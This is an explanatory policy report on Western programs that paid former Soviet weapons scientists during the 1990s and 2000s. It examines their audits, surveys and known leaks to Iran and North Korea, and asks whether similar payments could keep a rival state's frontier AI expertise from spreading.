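# Whether payments and inclusion could keep a rival state's frontier AI expertise from spreading

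## What problem were payments to weapons scientists meant to solve?

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, it left behind an enormous weapons industry and very little money to run it. In the following years, the United States, European governments and Japan paid scientists from that industry to do civilian research in their own countries, so that they would not sell what they knew to governments seeking nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A government worried about the spread of a rival's artificial intelligence (AI) expertise could in principle try the same approach, offering the rival's experts money, a job or a place in a joint project.

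An inclusion payment is an offer that a payer makes to a rival state's experts to keep their knowledge from spreading. The post-Soviet schemes were retention programs, which paid experts to stay where they were and do civilian work. Redirection means moving a person from weapons work to civilian work. A third party is any state or group other than the payer and the expert's own state.

### A weapons complex without a budget

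The Soviet weapons complex was huge, but the group of people who most worried Western officials was fairly small. In January 1992, CIA director Robert Gates told the US Senate that nearly a million former Soviet citizens worked on producing nuclear weapons and that one or two thousand of them could design one. Kosminsky's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation Can Reduce Nuclear Risks of Soviet Breakup* (1992), a Heritage Foundation paper, cites those figures and an estimate that three to five thousand people had experience making plutonium or enriching uranium. That November, the British government estimated that 10,000 to 15,000 people had some knowledge of nuclear weapons production and that 2,000 to 3,000 of them had access to the most sensitive information, according to Hansard (1992), the record of Parliament. The total is higher when chemical and biological weapons are included. The National Research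 Council's *Emigration of Scientists and Engineers* (1996) gives 10,000 to 20,000 people at the core of all three kinds of research in Russia, and a further 40,000 to 50,000 whose experience might interest a buyer. Those last numbers came from the Moscow center that was paying the scientists, which had no incentive to underestimate them.

For decades, Soviet state control had kept these scientists from leaving. Zinberg (1995) recalled in *The Missing Link?* that foreign travel was often a reward for loyalty to the party, and that delegates to scientific meetings abroad could easily pick out the KGB officer among them. By the time she wrote, an agreement between the United States and the former Soviet states covered the whereabouts of only several hundred nuclear scientists.

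State funding collapsed at about the same time as the controls. Russia planned to halve its weapons purchases in 1992, and US intelligence officials expected military research spending to drop by about 30 percent. At Arzamas-16, one of the two Soviet laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, managers told a visiting American committee that state funding had shrunk to roughly a quarter of its pre-1991 level. The committee's findings appear in the National Academies' *Introduction and Background* to a 1996 study of the payments. They include accounts from the Ioffe Institute, a physics institute in St. Petersburg, which spent 40 to 50 percent of its budget on research and equipment in 1991 but only 5 to 7 percent in 1995. The institute's director estimated that its total budget was worth a twentieth of what it had been.

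Pay collapsed too. In February 1992 the US secretary of state, James Baker, visited the other design laboratory, near Chelyabinsk in the Urals, where the best-paid scientists earned about 1,500 rubles a month. *Former Soviet Nuclear Lab Seeks U.S. Aid*, in the Los Angeles Times, put that at less than $15. The next month, *Soviet Science In Danger Of a Meltdown*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reported starting salaries in Moscow of about $10 and pay of about $35 for experienced physicists. By 1995–96, when the National Academies' committee made its visits, people usually said a mid-level researcher earned $100 a month, and salaries often arrived months late. Dollar figures are a good guide to what a foreign payer would have had to spend, but a poor one to how these families lived, since a ruble bought more inside Russia than the exchange rate implied.

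Baker told about a hundred of the scientists near Chelyabinsk that "outlaw regimes and terrorists may try to exploit your situation". American officials and analysts had Iran, Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea in mind. Some of the Russians thought the danger was overblown. Vladislav Nikitin, the laboratory's deputy director, said nobody had left and he knew of no job offers from abroad. He thought the talk of a brain drain was itself giving people the idea of leaving. Andrei Gagarinsky, a deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute, Moscow's leading nuclear research center, called the fear "mostly just talk" and added that scaring people was the only way to draw attention to the scientists' problems.

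Others had a more direct interest in raising alarm. Kosminsky accused Viktor Mikhailov, then a deputy minister in charge of nuclear power, of exaggerating the risks to win control of the $400 million that the US Congress had set aside for dismantling the Soviet arsenal. Laboratory managers, by contrast, had reason to play down defections, so neither the warnings nor the reassurances from inside Russia are strong evidence on their own.

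### Why guarding the files was not enough

Much of what a weapons designer knows isn't written down. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan 2007) borrows a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store, copy and send it. Tacit knowledge is what nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. People gain it through practice or from a colleague who already has it. Know-how includes both kinds and covers everything a person needs to know to build something.

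An American case shows the limits of documents alone, even for a competent group. In 1952 the United States set up a second nuclear weapons laboratory, at Livermore in California. Its designers could read everything that Los Alamos, the laboratory behind the first atomic bombs, had written down, but their first two test devices fizzled. One explosion was so weak that the tower holding the device stayed up. Dennis recounts this in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal, and acknowledges that Livermore wanted weapons quite unlike those of Los Alamos, so the files did not describe exactly what it was building. Still, its designers had good training, full clearance and ample support, but no experience of building a bomb.

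According to Dennis, an American laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good weapons designer, and even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only 50 people at that level. Designers take their skill with them when they leave, so a state that hired a Soviet designer could hope to skip some of those years. Western governments therefore took an interest in the people as well as the blueprints and the plutonium.

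It is less clear how much a buyer would gain from one recruit. MacKenzie and Spinardi pointed out in The Independent that the physicists of the wartime bomb project had expected the design work to be easy, but Los Alamos ended up with several thousand staff, many of them on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated. A single designer has only part of that staff's knowledge. Dennis doubts that a lack of tacit knowledge would stop a weapons program outright, but he expects it to cause more early failures, higher costs and a longer wait. If he is right, a payment that kept a designer at home would have delayed a buyer's program.

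### Five conditions

The case for paying the scientists depends on five conditions:

1. The dangerous knowledge is scarce, and people hold it.
2. Those people are idle or poor.
3. The dangerous buyers are few.
4. The experts' own state wants them to stay.
5. A small sum changes what they choose to do.

The evidence that weapons designers were scarce is Gates's estimate of one or two thousand and the ten years it takes to train one. Idleness was easy to see at the Kurchatov Institute, where a three-year-old experimental fusion reactor sat unused because nobody could pay for spare parts or liquid helium. The head of its department said many of the staff had nothing to do all day.

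Poverty by itself was a weaker reason for concern, since most Russian scientists were poor and many escaped poverty without help. Several directors told the National Research Council's committee that their best people had gone into business inside Russia, and the committee judged these departures more harmful to Russian science than emigration. Bomb and missile designers had fewer alternatives. *Proliferation and the Former Soviet Union*, a 1994 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, ranked them as the greatest concern because their work had no close civilian counterpart, while chemical and biological weapons specialists had skills with more obvious civilian uses.

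Sources disagree widely on how many scientists left the country. Zinberg passed on a Russian ministry's estimate that about 90,000 had left in 1991 alone. The National Research Council preferred the figures of a Russian statistical center, which counted slightly over 2,000 emigrants a year from the whole science sector between 1990 and 1993. The gap matters less than it seems for stopping the spread of weapons. Zinberg pointed out that five scientists going to work for Iran or Libya would pose the same danger whether 100 or 100,000 left in total. The ministry estimated that nearly all the emigrants of 1991 went to Israel, Germany or the United States. Western funders could regard a Moscow physicist's move to the University of Minnesota as harmless, and they had only a handful of governments to outbid.

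Russia's leaders wanted the experts to stay. According to declassified American records published and summarized in *The First Months of U.S. Relations with the New Russia, 1992* (Savranskaya and Blanton 2023), President Boris Yeltsin told Baker in January 1992 that the $400 million from Congress could help him with the brain drain by "finding an honorable use for the talents" of nuclear scientists. Days later he raised the subject with President George H. W. Bush at Camp David. In February Yeltsin ordered priority salaries for the weapons laboratories, but the order had little effect. Mikhailov (1993), by then the minister of atomic energy, wrote to Yeltsin that the two laboratories were owed 9.5 billion rubles and had not paid their staff for July. Two years later, in the National Security Archive's *Government Telegram*, a member of the Russian parliament complained that nobody had carried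 out the order and that Arzamas-16 had no money for its May salaries.

The foreign payer and the home government both wanted the weapons scientists to stay where they were, and the home government was short of cash. Their interests did not entirely match, however. In January 1995 a leaked report from Russia's counterintelligence service accused an American-funded science foundation of helping Americans steal Russian ideas, though the science minister and many leading scientists denounced the report.

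Kosminsky cited a calculation by scientists at an American national laboratory that the $100,000 salary of one good American scientist would pay about a thousand highly skilled Russian technicians. Kosminsky thought this optimistic, since Russians would soon ask for more, but the labor was cheap even at many times that cost.

There is little evidence from the time on whether a small sum would change anyone's decision. Yevgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of the laboratory that Baker visited, rejected payments for doing nothing. He predicted that all his staff would stay in Russia if the laboratory remained open and had challenging projects, which suggests that money would work mainly by keeping the laboratory running. Parachini, Mosher and colleagues (2005), in a briefing for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued that a simple model of supply and demand leaves out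 the barriers and disincentives that kept actual sales of expertise rare. Carrigan found that states that succeeded in building nuclear weapons almost never recruited foreigners for significant work, and instead sent their own scientists abroad to train and then brought them home. Where no state was hiring, a grant to a Russian designer may have relieved hardship without preventing any spread of expertise.

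### Three ways for AI know-how to spread

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Building one takes know-how and compute, which is the computing power, mostly from specialized chips, used to train and run models. Like a bomb designer's know-how, an AI engineer's is partly tacit. Engineers learn from experience and from one another which data to use, or how to keep a training run going across many thousands of chips. In the AI case, the payer would be the United States, perhaps with its allies, and the rival would be above all China, which has the strongest AI developers outside the United States. Chinese AI researchers, unlike the physicists of 1992, work in a rich and growing industry. Russia, which received the earlier payments, matters much less in AI.

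The "spread" of this know-how can mean its movement from the rival to third parties, within the rival's own programs, or from a joint project back to the rival.

Payments to former Soviet weapons scientists were meant only to keep their expertise from spreading to third parties. The equivalent in AI would be a Chinese researcher leaving to build models for another government or a terrorist group. The U.S. Congress' *Former Soviet Union Demilitarization Act of 1992* authorized spending to prevent the diversion of weapons expertise "to terrorist groups or third countries", and the GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1999) still defined the risk in almost the same terms. But Carrigan notes that American and Russian officials worried so much about scientists leaving Russia that they did little to monitor who came in for training, and that by 2003 Russia had trained hundreds of Iranian scientists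 and engineers at its reactor sites.

Know-how spreads inside a rival's own programs when, for example, a researcher takes a Chinese company's methods to a military laboratory or teaches them to a second company. The programs that paid former Soviet weapons scientists made no attempt to prevent the equivalent within Russia. Russia already had the designers and most of an arsenal that the British government put at some 27,000 warheads. The 1992 law did attach conditions to aid. The president had to certify each year that a country receiving it was committed to forgoing military modernization beyond its legitimate defense needs. Those conditions limited what the Russian state built and bought, but they didn't stop Russian designers from sharing what they knew with each other. The Office of Technology Assessment even counted it as an advantage that civilian projects would let Russia keep its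 "valuable stock of human capital".

In a joint AI project, Chinese researchers could learn methods from American colleagues and take them home. Opponents in the Pentagon and the National Security Council raised a similar objection in 1992, fearing that any cooperation with Moscow would eventually compromise American military technology. Kosminsky, who favored large-scale cooperation, treated this danger as a side effect to contain. He proposed placing American managers in the Russian laboratories, releasing money for only short periods at a time, and making the transfer of sensitive technology nearly one-way, with the United States buying Russian know-how and sharing as little as possible of its own. Russia would have to accept this imbalance in exchange for American money.

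## How did the payment programs work, and what did they achieve?

Russia had a more equal part in the first large payment program than Kosminsky had proposed. This program was the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, an international organization that Russia founded with the United States, the European Union and Japan. Alessi and Lehman (1998), two Americans who helped to run the center, wrote in *Science in the Pursuit of Peace* that the four parties signed the agreement in November 1992, but that the Russian parliament, then feuding with Yeltsin, refused to consider it. The center did not open until March 1994, with the approval of the Russian government alone. Ukraine was reluctant to join a center based in Moscow, so it set up the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine (STCU) with the United States, Canada and Sweden. The STCU began funding projects from Kyiv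 in 1995.

The US Department of Energy, which oversees the American nuclear weapons laboratories, ran two more programs. Its Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention (IPP), which began in 1994, paired former Soviet institutes with American companies. The Nuclear Cities Initiative, which began in 1998, tried to create civilian jobs in the closed cities where Russia designed and built its bombs.

### From a proposal to a bank account

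To get paid through the ISTC, a team of scientists wrote a research proposal that named its members and their specialties, and their institute sent it to their own government. The government had to approve the project and certify that the people listed had weapons expertise. Moscow could therefore exclude anyone it chose, and the US State Department had no independent way to check the people Moscow let in.

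The center then sent the proposal to the countries that might pay for it. *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), an audit of both centers by GAO, the investigative agency of the US Congress, describes the American review. Officials in Washington checked each proposal for conflicts with American policy and for possible military uses, while scientists from the national laboratories judged the research. The officials rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads. They also wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of each team. There was never enough money for all the good proposals. Before a board meeting in March 2001, the State Department reviewed 148 proposals for the Moscow center, found that 92 met its criteria and funded 31.

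Once the governing board approved a project, the center's staff agreed on a work plan with the team. The scientists filled in timesheets, their institute sent reports every quarter, and the center paid each person's wages straight into a personal bank account, free of tax. A senior weapons scientist earned $20 to $22 a day on average, when the average daily wage was about $4 in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. The centers paid for at most 220 days a year, so even a full-time participant at that rate earned less than $5,000 a year. The institute could receive no more than a tenth of the project's cost for overheads such as heat and electricity.

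Center staff visited each project at least once and interviewed scientists in private, but had to give the institute 20 to 35 days' notice. Most of the problems they found were small. The worst violation officials in Kyiv could recall was by a scientist who charged a project for time spent in the hospital and paid the money back.

An IPP project also needed two American partners. One was a national laboratory, such as Los Alamos or Livermore, which usually wrote the proposal and supervised the work. The other was a company, which matched the department's contribution with cash, equipment or staff time and hoped to sell what the project produced. The department wanted the grant to top up a scientist's salary for a while and the company's business to provide a lasting job afterwards.

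In its early years IPP paid institutes rather than individual scientists. GAO's *U.S. Assistance to Russian Scientists* describes fixed-price contracts that paid an institute when it delivered the work. By June 1998 the program had spent $63.5 million, of which only 37 percent had gone to institutes in the former Soviet Union. Most of the rest had stayed with the American national laboratories. GAO could not establish how much had reached the scientists, because the institutes' overhead charges, taxes and other fees came out first. Congress then limited the laboratories to 35 percent of the program's funds. By 2007 the department was paying participants through their personal accounts, and it sent the money through the ISTC, the STCU or an American nonprofit, the Civilian Research and Development Foundation, to avoid foreign taxes.

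This route was slow. Getting a payment from Washington to a scientist in Russia could involve as many as seven offices and organizations. For its 2007 audit of IPP, GAO interviewed staff at 22 Russian and Ukrainian institutes, and scientists at nine of them reported waiting between three months and a year for their pay. On a project to develop a detector for hidden explosives, the American company had to cover the Russians' salaries until the government's money arrived. These delays were a serious flaw because the program was meant for people who might sell their skills out of need.

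### Jobs in the closed cities

Ten closed cities formed the core of the Soviet nuclear weapons complex, and many of them were not on public maps until 1992. About 760,000 people lived there, and about 122,000 of them worked in the main nuclear enterprises. Russia wanted to shrink the complex, and its officials estimated that this would require 30,000 to 50,000 new civilian jobs. In September 1998 the United States agreed to help create them through the Nuclear Cities Initiative. The Department of Energy began with Sarov (formerly Arzamas-16), Snezhinsk (home of the laboratory that Baker had visited) and Zheleznogorsk.

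By December 2000 the initiative had spent $15.9 million, about 70 percent of it in the United States, and employed about 370 people, mostly part-time. GAO reported in May 2001 that a new computing center in Sarov provided about 40 percent of this work. The center's part-time employees still did weapons-related work at the city's design laboratory, which also paid them a salary. About half of the initiative's 26 projects were not intended to create jobs for weapons scientists. They included school exchanges, medical equipment and a loan program whose customers were mostly shops. American officials hoped that better services would make the cities more attractive to investors, but none of the industry officials GAO interviewed said this would make them more likely to invest. Russia's atomic energy ministry also objected to these projects and wanted help creating about 1,500 jobs a year.

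Local obstacles stopped other projects. The department spent about $114,000 on a plan to grow canola near Zheleznogorsk, but the mayor preferred barley, which could also be used to make beer and vodka and bring the city tax revenue. A plan to recycle mercury lamps in the same city failed because the ministry would not let the technology leave the restricted area. Visitors had to apply for a permit at least 45 days ahead, and the department listed 25 times since 1999 that Russia had denied access to American officials or members of Congress.

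A plan to make kidney dialysis supplies in a former weapons assembly plant looked more promising. It was expected to create about 150 full-time jobs, but production had not yet begun. The most successful business the auditors saw was run by an American computer company in Sarov, without help from the US government. The company had started hiring former weapons scientists there about seven years earlier and now employed around 100 of them.

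The initiative depended on an agreement between the two governments. They did not renew the agreement when it expired, and the initiative ended in September 2006. That same month the deputy head of Russia's atomic energy agency said that Russia no longer needed American assistance and found it easier to pay for its own nuclear security projects.

### Who received the money

IPP outlived the Nuclear Cities Initiative, and by 2007 it had cost about $309 million. The Department of Energy said the program had supplemented the pay of more than 16,770 scientists, engineers and technicians and had helped create 2,790 long-term private-sector jobs. To check these claims, GAO selected 207 of the program's 929 projects and obtained or reconstructed complete payment records for 97 of them.

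The records covered 6,453 people, who had received $25.1 million between them. More than half, 3,472 people, had claimed no weapons experience on their payment forms, and they had received about 40 percent of the money. Another 2007 finding, based on birth years rather than people's accounts of their careers, was that 972 participants were born in 1970 or later, so they were 21 at most when the Soviet Union broke up. The department's rules required at least 60 percent of each team to have relevant experience from before 1991, but 58 of the 97 projects broke that rule.

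These percentages may not hold for the whole program, because the auditors chose the projects by judgment, not at random. Some participants may have hidden a weapons background. Three American laboratory officials said that Russian law forbade them to ask. After an earlier audit found that 90 percent of one team had no weapons experience, staff at the American laboratory in charge insisted that the Russians had orders not to discuss it. But GAO found from the payment records that nothing had stopped the project's leader and other scientists from declaring their backgrounds. Secrecy also doesn't explain the birth dates or the turnover as easily. One project proposed a team of 27 and eventually paid 152 people, and the department's files showed no sign that anyone there had reviewed the additional names.

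The job figures were weaker still, because they came from unaudited reports by companies and institutes. The Institute of Nuclear Research in Russia had reported 350 new jobs, but its officials told the auditors that no more than 160 people had worked there on the resulting business, most of them part-time. The officials could not account for jobs at other participating institutes. An official at a large American company had estimated its total by dividing what the company spent at the institutes by the average salary of a Russian engineer. The department also counted 510 jobs from a project on thorium fuel for nuclear reactors. A separate department contract had supported more than 400 of them, and by the time of the audit no more than 12 people were still doing related work.

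GAO had already found some of these problems in its 1999 audit, which examined 79 projects and 15 Russian institutes. It told Congress that program officials did not always know how many scientists they were paying or whether they were reaching the most important ones. Congress responded by forbidding the program to pay people who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. Eight years later the department still had no reliable way to enforce that rule.

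By then, officials at 10 of the 22 institutes said, the money was also helping them recruit and keep younger scientists who might otherwise have emigrated to the United States or other Western countries. In those cases the United States was in effect paying scientists to stay in Russia, which did nothing to keep their knowledge from a hostile government. The State Department had already decided that 17 of the institutes in its own program could manage without help, yet IPP was still funding 35 projects at them. One was the Kurchatov Institute, whose fusion researchers had once sat idle for lack of spare parts. IPP had also expanded to Iraq and Libya. By May 2007 the Department of Energy had spent $934,000 on its Libyan projects, about $24,000 of it in Libya.

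The department answered that Russia's recovery was uneven and that foreign governments might still try to recruit particular specialists. But after the audit, according to GAO, it canceled two projects at an institute of possible concern, set out to end more than 50 at lower-priority institutes and had its intelligence office check participants' names. It also dropped its published targets for jobs and for the number of scientists in the program. It kept only one performance measure, the share of funding that came from sources other than the US government, which does not measure whether anyone's expertise had stayed in place.

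### Half a year of civilian work

The ISTC did better in audits. In 2001 GAO examined 35 projects in Russia and Ukraine and found that the centers' staff were generally following their monitoring procedures. GAO was more concerned about what the scientists did when they weren't working on the projects. About 6,500 senior weapons scientists worked on American-funded projects in 2000, three-quarters of them for 100 days or less and nearly half for 50 or less. On other days they were free to do weapons research for their institutes, and neither the centers nor the auditors had the right to track them.

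This objection dated from the center's early years. In 1995 newspapers obtained a draft of an earlier GAO report and ran headlines suggesting that American money was helping Russia build nuclear arms. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of the International Science and Technology Center* (1996) found no evidence that the center's funds had supported military work. Its committee had paid special attention to the charge while visiting 13 institutes and meeting about 100 scientists. Grants covered about half of a researcher's time on average, and the committee approved of this, partly because even part-time support encouraged openness and contact with foreigners. Officials at the center said they had never set out to stop all weapons work in Russia.

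Their answer is sound if the payer only wants to keep expertise away from third parties. A payer that also wanted to slow the rival's own program would gain much less.

The grants also helped keep the institutes open. The ISTC supplied between 10 and 50 percent of the budget at some institutes the committee visited. At Arzamas-16, about 50 projects supported some 1,200 scientists for half their time. Before approving a project, American reviewers weighed the risk that the grant might sustain a weapons institute that would otherwise have cut back its research for lack of money. But if Avrorin was right that a working laboratory would keep his staff in Russia, funders could hardly keep the scientists there while letting the institutes decline.

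Alessi and Lehman called the center a "safety valve" that had helped prevent a large-scale loss of weapons scientists. By mid-1998 it had funded projects worth nearly $175 million, involving 21,000 scientists and engineers, or a little over $8,000 a person including equipment and overhead. Alessi and Lehman thought the center had escaped much of the anti-American feeling in Russia because it kept a low profile and treated Russia as an equal, with its own contribution to make and a vote on the board. They admitted that the center could not stop everyone, since "some people have their price". Both men had a stake in the center's reputation, because Alessi had been its first American board member, Lehman chaired the board, and they were asking Congress for more money.

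The National Research Council judged the ISTC inexpensive and successful at reducing scientists' incentives to sell what they knew. But it likewise conceded that the center could not prevent determined espionage by someone like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed American bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

### Would the scientists have left without the money?

The number of grants doesn't show whether they worked, because that depends on how many recipients would have sold their expertise without one, and the programs had no comparison group from which to estimate this. The size of the target group was also uncertain. Estimates by officials at the centers ranged from 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists in 1991, so the 9,700 whom the United States had funded through the centers by the end of 2000 were between an eighth and a third of the total.

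Deborah Yarsike Ball, an analyst at the Livermore laboratory, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist, conducted the survey that came closest to filling this gap. They introduced the problem in a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars who study the region, writing that they had seen "no evidence that these programs are effective". Ball presented their results in December 2004, a decade after the ISTC opened, and said that, to her knowledge, no one had systematically compared participants with nonparticipants before. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of her talk, describes a sample of more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. Half had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success and 38 percent had never applied.

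About one in five scientists said they would consider working in a "rogue" state (Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea), a share also reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005). The share was 12 percent among scientists with a Western grant and 25 percent among those without one. With half the sample in each group, these figures would average about 18.5 percent, not the 21 percent Ball gave for the whole sample, and the summary does not explain the difference. Scientists with Western grants were also less willing to go than those who had only Russian grants. Past weapons work made no difference. Ball concluded that "the programs work".

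The gap between 12 and 25 percent is large, but the grants may not have caused all of it. To get a grant, a scientist needed the home government's approval and a proposal that impressed foreign reviewers, and the people who managed both probably already had better prospects and more Western friends. Unsuccessful applicants would make a fairer comparison, since they had also wanted Western money, but Ball's summary figures combine them with people who never applied. Recipients may also have felt awkward telling Western researchers that they would work for North Korea. The State Department paid for the survey and for many of the grants.

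In any case, a questionnaire can't reliably show who would take a job in Tehran. Someone who says yes may never receive an offer, or may turn one down because it means moving a family, while someone who says no may later accept a good enough offer or sell documents without leaving home. The survey also missed anyone who had already left. Most importantly, the atomic energy ministry refused access to its institutes, so the sample left out the nuclear weapons laboratories that had prompted the effort.

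Another survey, conducted for the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, did reach them. *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov, 2001) covers employees in five nuclear cities, including Sarov and Snezhinsk, and at three missile enterprises. In the nuclear cities, more than 62 percent earned less than $50 a month, so three days on an ISTC project would have paid them more than a month at their regular job. About 58 percent had to take second jobs. Yet only 14 percent said they would like to work outside Russia, and 6 percent were interested in moving "any place at all". One respondent saw no moral difficulty, explaining that "the main thing is that I should be paid money".

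The missile specialists were more willing to leave. A quarter wanted to emigrate, and 21 percent said they would work in another country's military complex. But only 28 percent had been forced to take second jobs, about half the share in the nuclear cities, so hardship alone does not explain who wanted to leave. The published findings do not separate people with Western grants from those without, so they show how large the risk might have been among the relevant specialists but not whether the payments reduced it.

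Government controls and, later, economic growth also helped keep the scientists in place. The ISTC gave its largest number of grants to the two nuclear design laboratories, at Arzamas-16 and Chelyabinsk-70 (now Snezhinsk). The National Research Council noted that the government seemed to allow very little emigration from Arzamas-16, and that tight controls and a remote location made it harder for a foreign buyer to lure people from there than from elsewhere. If its designers stayed, the controls and location may deserve as much credit as the grants. The Russian economy grew by about 6 percent a year from 1998 to 2006, and by 2007 officials at 14 of the 22 institutes that GAO contacted said that salaries arrived regularly and that there was little danger of scientists moving to countries of concern. Some expertise did reach Iran, Iraq and North Korea despite the programs, but we cannot tell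 from those cases how much more would have spread without them.

The payments probably reduced the temptation to sell expertise for some people, especially in the worst years. Many of the institute officials GAO interviewed remembered the money as particularly helpful in the late 1990s, and a wage five times the national average must have mattered to a family living on $50 a month. Nobody knows how many sales the payments prevented, and the number could be very small.

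### Russia leaves the center

As Russia grew richer, its government lost interest in the arrangement. In July 2007 a senior official of Russia's atomic energy agency told the American auditors that IPP was no longer relevant, because the economy was strong and Russian scientists no longer posed a risk. In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia's withdrawal from the ISTC as well. The funders could do little about it, since every project needed the approval of the scientists' government. The withdrawal took effect in 2015, and the center moved its headquarters from Moscow to Kazakhstan.

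## Which Soviet weapons knowledge reached Iran, Iraq and North Korea anyway?

Soviet weapons specialists or institutes helped Iran, Iraq or North Korea, or tried to, in only a handful of known cases. The largest attempt came in 1992, before any of the payment programs had opened. The most disputed case began in 1995 in Kyiv, where the STCU was just starting to fund projects.

### Missile engineers at a Moscow airport

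The Makeyev design bureau in Miass, in the Urals, developed missiles for Soviet submarines. In February 1992 Anatoly Rubtsov, a Russian who was working for North Korea but posing as a government official, began recruiting its staff for jobs abroad at $1,500 to $4,000 a month. The pay figures come from the *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments*, which CNS, an American research center, compiled mostly from press reports. *How North Korea Built a Nuclear Arsenal* (Shuster, 2018) traces the scheme to a conference in Beijing in April 1991, where North Koreans approached Rubtsov, a physicist who had worked at a secret missile plant. They wanted him to set up a research institute in their country and staff it with Russians.

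Ten recruits flew to North Korea in August 1992 to check that the offer was genuine. On October 15 Russian police stopped a group of 32 at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport, and three weeks later they stopped a second group, bringing the total to 64. The authorities held the first group at a rest house near Moscow for two months before the engineers went home to Miass. Russia also expelled two North Korean diplomats, according to The Independent's *Russia blocks scientists' departure*. A Russian security official said the bureau had been short of money and the recruiter had claimed to have Moscow's approval. Some of the engineers may therefore have thought the job was authorized.

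Reports that Russia also stopped 36 nuclear physicists on their way to North Korea are less reliable. Some place the incident in Moscow and others in Khabarovsk, which CNS notes reportedly had no scheduled flights to North Korea.

Some missile expertise probably did get through. In December 2017 Yuri Solomonov, a leading Russian missile designer, told a state-run newspaper that Russian scientists had worked on North Korea's weapons program in the 1990s. This is fairly strong evidence, because Russia was blaming Ukraine for North Korea's missiles at the time and had nothing to gain from the admission, but it doesn't establish what the scientists contributed. Arms Control Wonk's *What Is North Korea Capable Of?* (2009), a post on a blog for weapons specialists, concluded that a Makeyev team had "pretty clearly" helped North Korea copy a Soviet submarine missile, based on the airport arrests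 and leaked sightings of the missile. A Washington Post investigation reprinted by the South African site IOL matched Makeyev designs to later North Korean missiles, but called part of the evidence circumstantial.

The Makeyev engineers fit the case for payments better than anyone else in these episodes. They were poor, their employer was in trouble, and an expert at another Russian defense firm blamed low wages for their attempt to leave. But the ISTC did not open until 17 months after the first group reached the airport. It would also have offered them less than $5,000 a year, while Rubtsov offered at least $18,000. A grant could have competed only if the engineers placed a high value on staying at home.

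The police kept the specialists in Russia, and the government had its own reasons for stopping them. According to *Russia's Policy in the Run-Up to the First North Korean Nuclear Crisis* (Radchenko, 2015), the government wanted loans from South Korea and took a hard line on the North partly to please Seoul. In January 1993 the deputy foreign minister, Georgy Kunadze, obtained a North Korean promise not to employ Russian missile and nuclear specialists, after threatening to suspend diplomatic relations. Kunadze later told Shuster that these were only "mild assurances". He said that Russia's borders were open and that scientists who went to North Korea were breaking no Russian law.

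### A diamond maker in Iran

In a November 2011 report on Iran's nuclear program, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA 2011) described "strong indications" that a foreign expert's work had assisted Iranian experiments with high explosives relevant to a nuclear weapon. The agency did not name the expert, but news reports soon identified him as Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had spent about three decades at Chelyabinsk-70, the design laboratory that Baker visited in 1992.

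*Russian Scientist Helped Nuclear Program?*, by Albright, Brannan and colleagues, gives the fullest account of how Danilenko got to Iran, based partly on internal IAEA documents. He left the laboratory in 1989 or 1991, moved to Ukraine and founded a company in Kyiv that used explosions to make tiny industrial diamonds. The company was struggling by the mid-1990s, and in mid-1995 he contacted the Iranian embassy and offered his expertise in diamonds. Seyed Abbas Shahmoradi replied, and Danilenko signed a contract with him. Shahmoradi headed the Physics Research Center, which according to Albright and his colleagues ran Iran's secret nuclear work.

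The IAEA confirmed through three separate routes, including Danilenko himself, that he was in Iran from about 1996 to about 2002, officially to help make diamonds, and that he lectured there on the physics of explosions. Some news coverage claimed more than the agency had. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, wrote that the IAEA had confirmed in several ways that Iran used his skills to develop a detonator, but the three routes had not confirmed that.

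Danilenko told the same broadcaster that the accusation was "black PR". He said he understood nothing of nuclear physics, had lectured only on making diamonds, and would never have been free to leave Iran if he had known its secrets. Porter (2011), in *IAEA's 'Soviet Nuclear Scientist' Never Worked on Weapons*, argued that Danilenko had worked solely on diamonds since the start of his career. That is hard to believe of someone who spent 30 years at a weapons laboratory. Gorwitz, in *Vyacheslav Danilenko*, notes that Danilenko has described his diamond research there in the early 1960s but not what he did afterwards. Gorwitz adds that his research group studied explosions for weapons, but concedes that open sources do not reveal how much he told the Iranians.

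The technical evidence is that a method for monitoring explosions in one of Danilenko's papers closely matched one in material a member state gave the IAEA about an Iranian experiment. But the paper had been in print for more than a decade, so the Iranians could have learned the method by reading it. Albright found it "preposterous" that the head of a secret nuclear program would hire such a man for diamonds alone. His inference about what Shahmoradi wanted is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence of what Danilenko gave him. Danilenko told the IAEA he could not rule out that Iran had used his information for other purposes.

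The IAEA also linked one of Danilenko's publications to a large explosives chamber that it believed Iran had installed at a military site in 2000. Porter (2011), in *Ex-Inspector Rejects IAEA Iran Bomb Test Chamber Claim*, reported that a former IAEA inspector rejected the claim and that Danilenko denied any part in building such a chamber. Inspectors who visited the building in 2015 found no chamber, but Iran had rebuilt much of the area by then, and new satellite images supported the view that a large cylinder had been at the site in 2000. The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran’s Nuclear Programme* (2015) concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon until the end of 2003. It was more cautious about Danilenko than the agency's 2011 report, citing information that Iran "could have benefitted" from him. Iran confirmed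 that he had been in the country and repeated that he had worked on diamonds.

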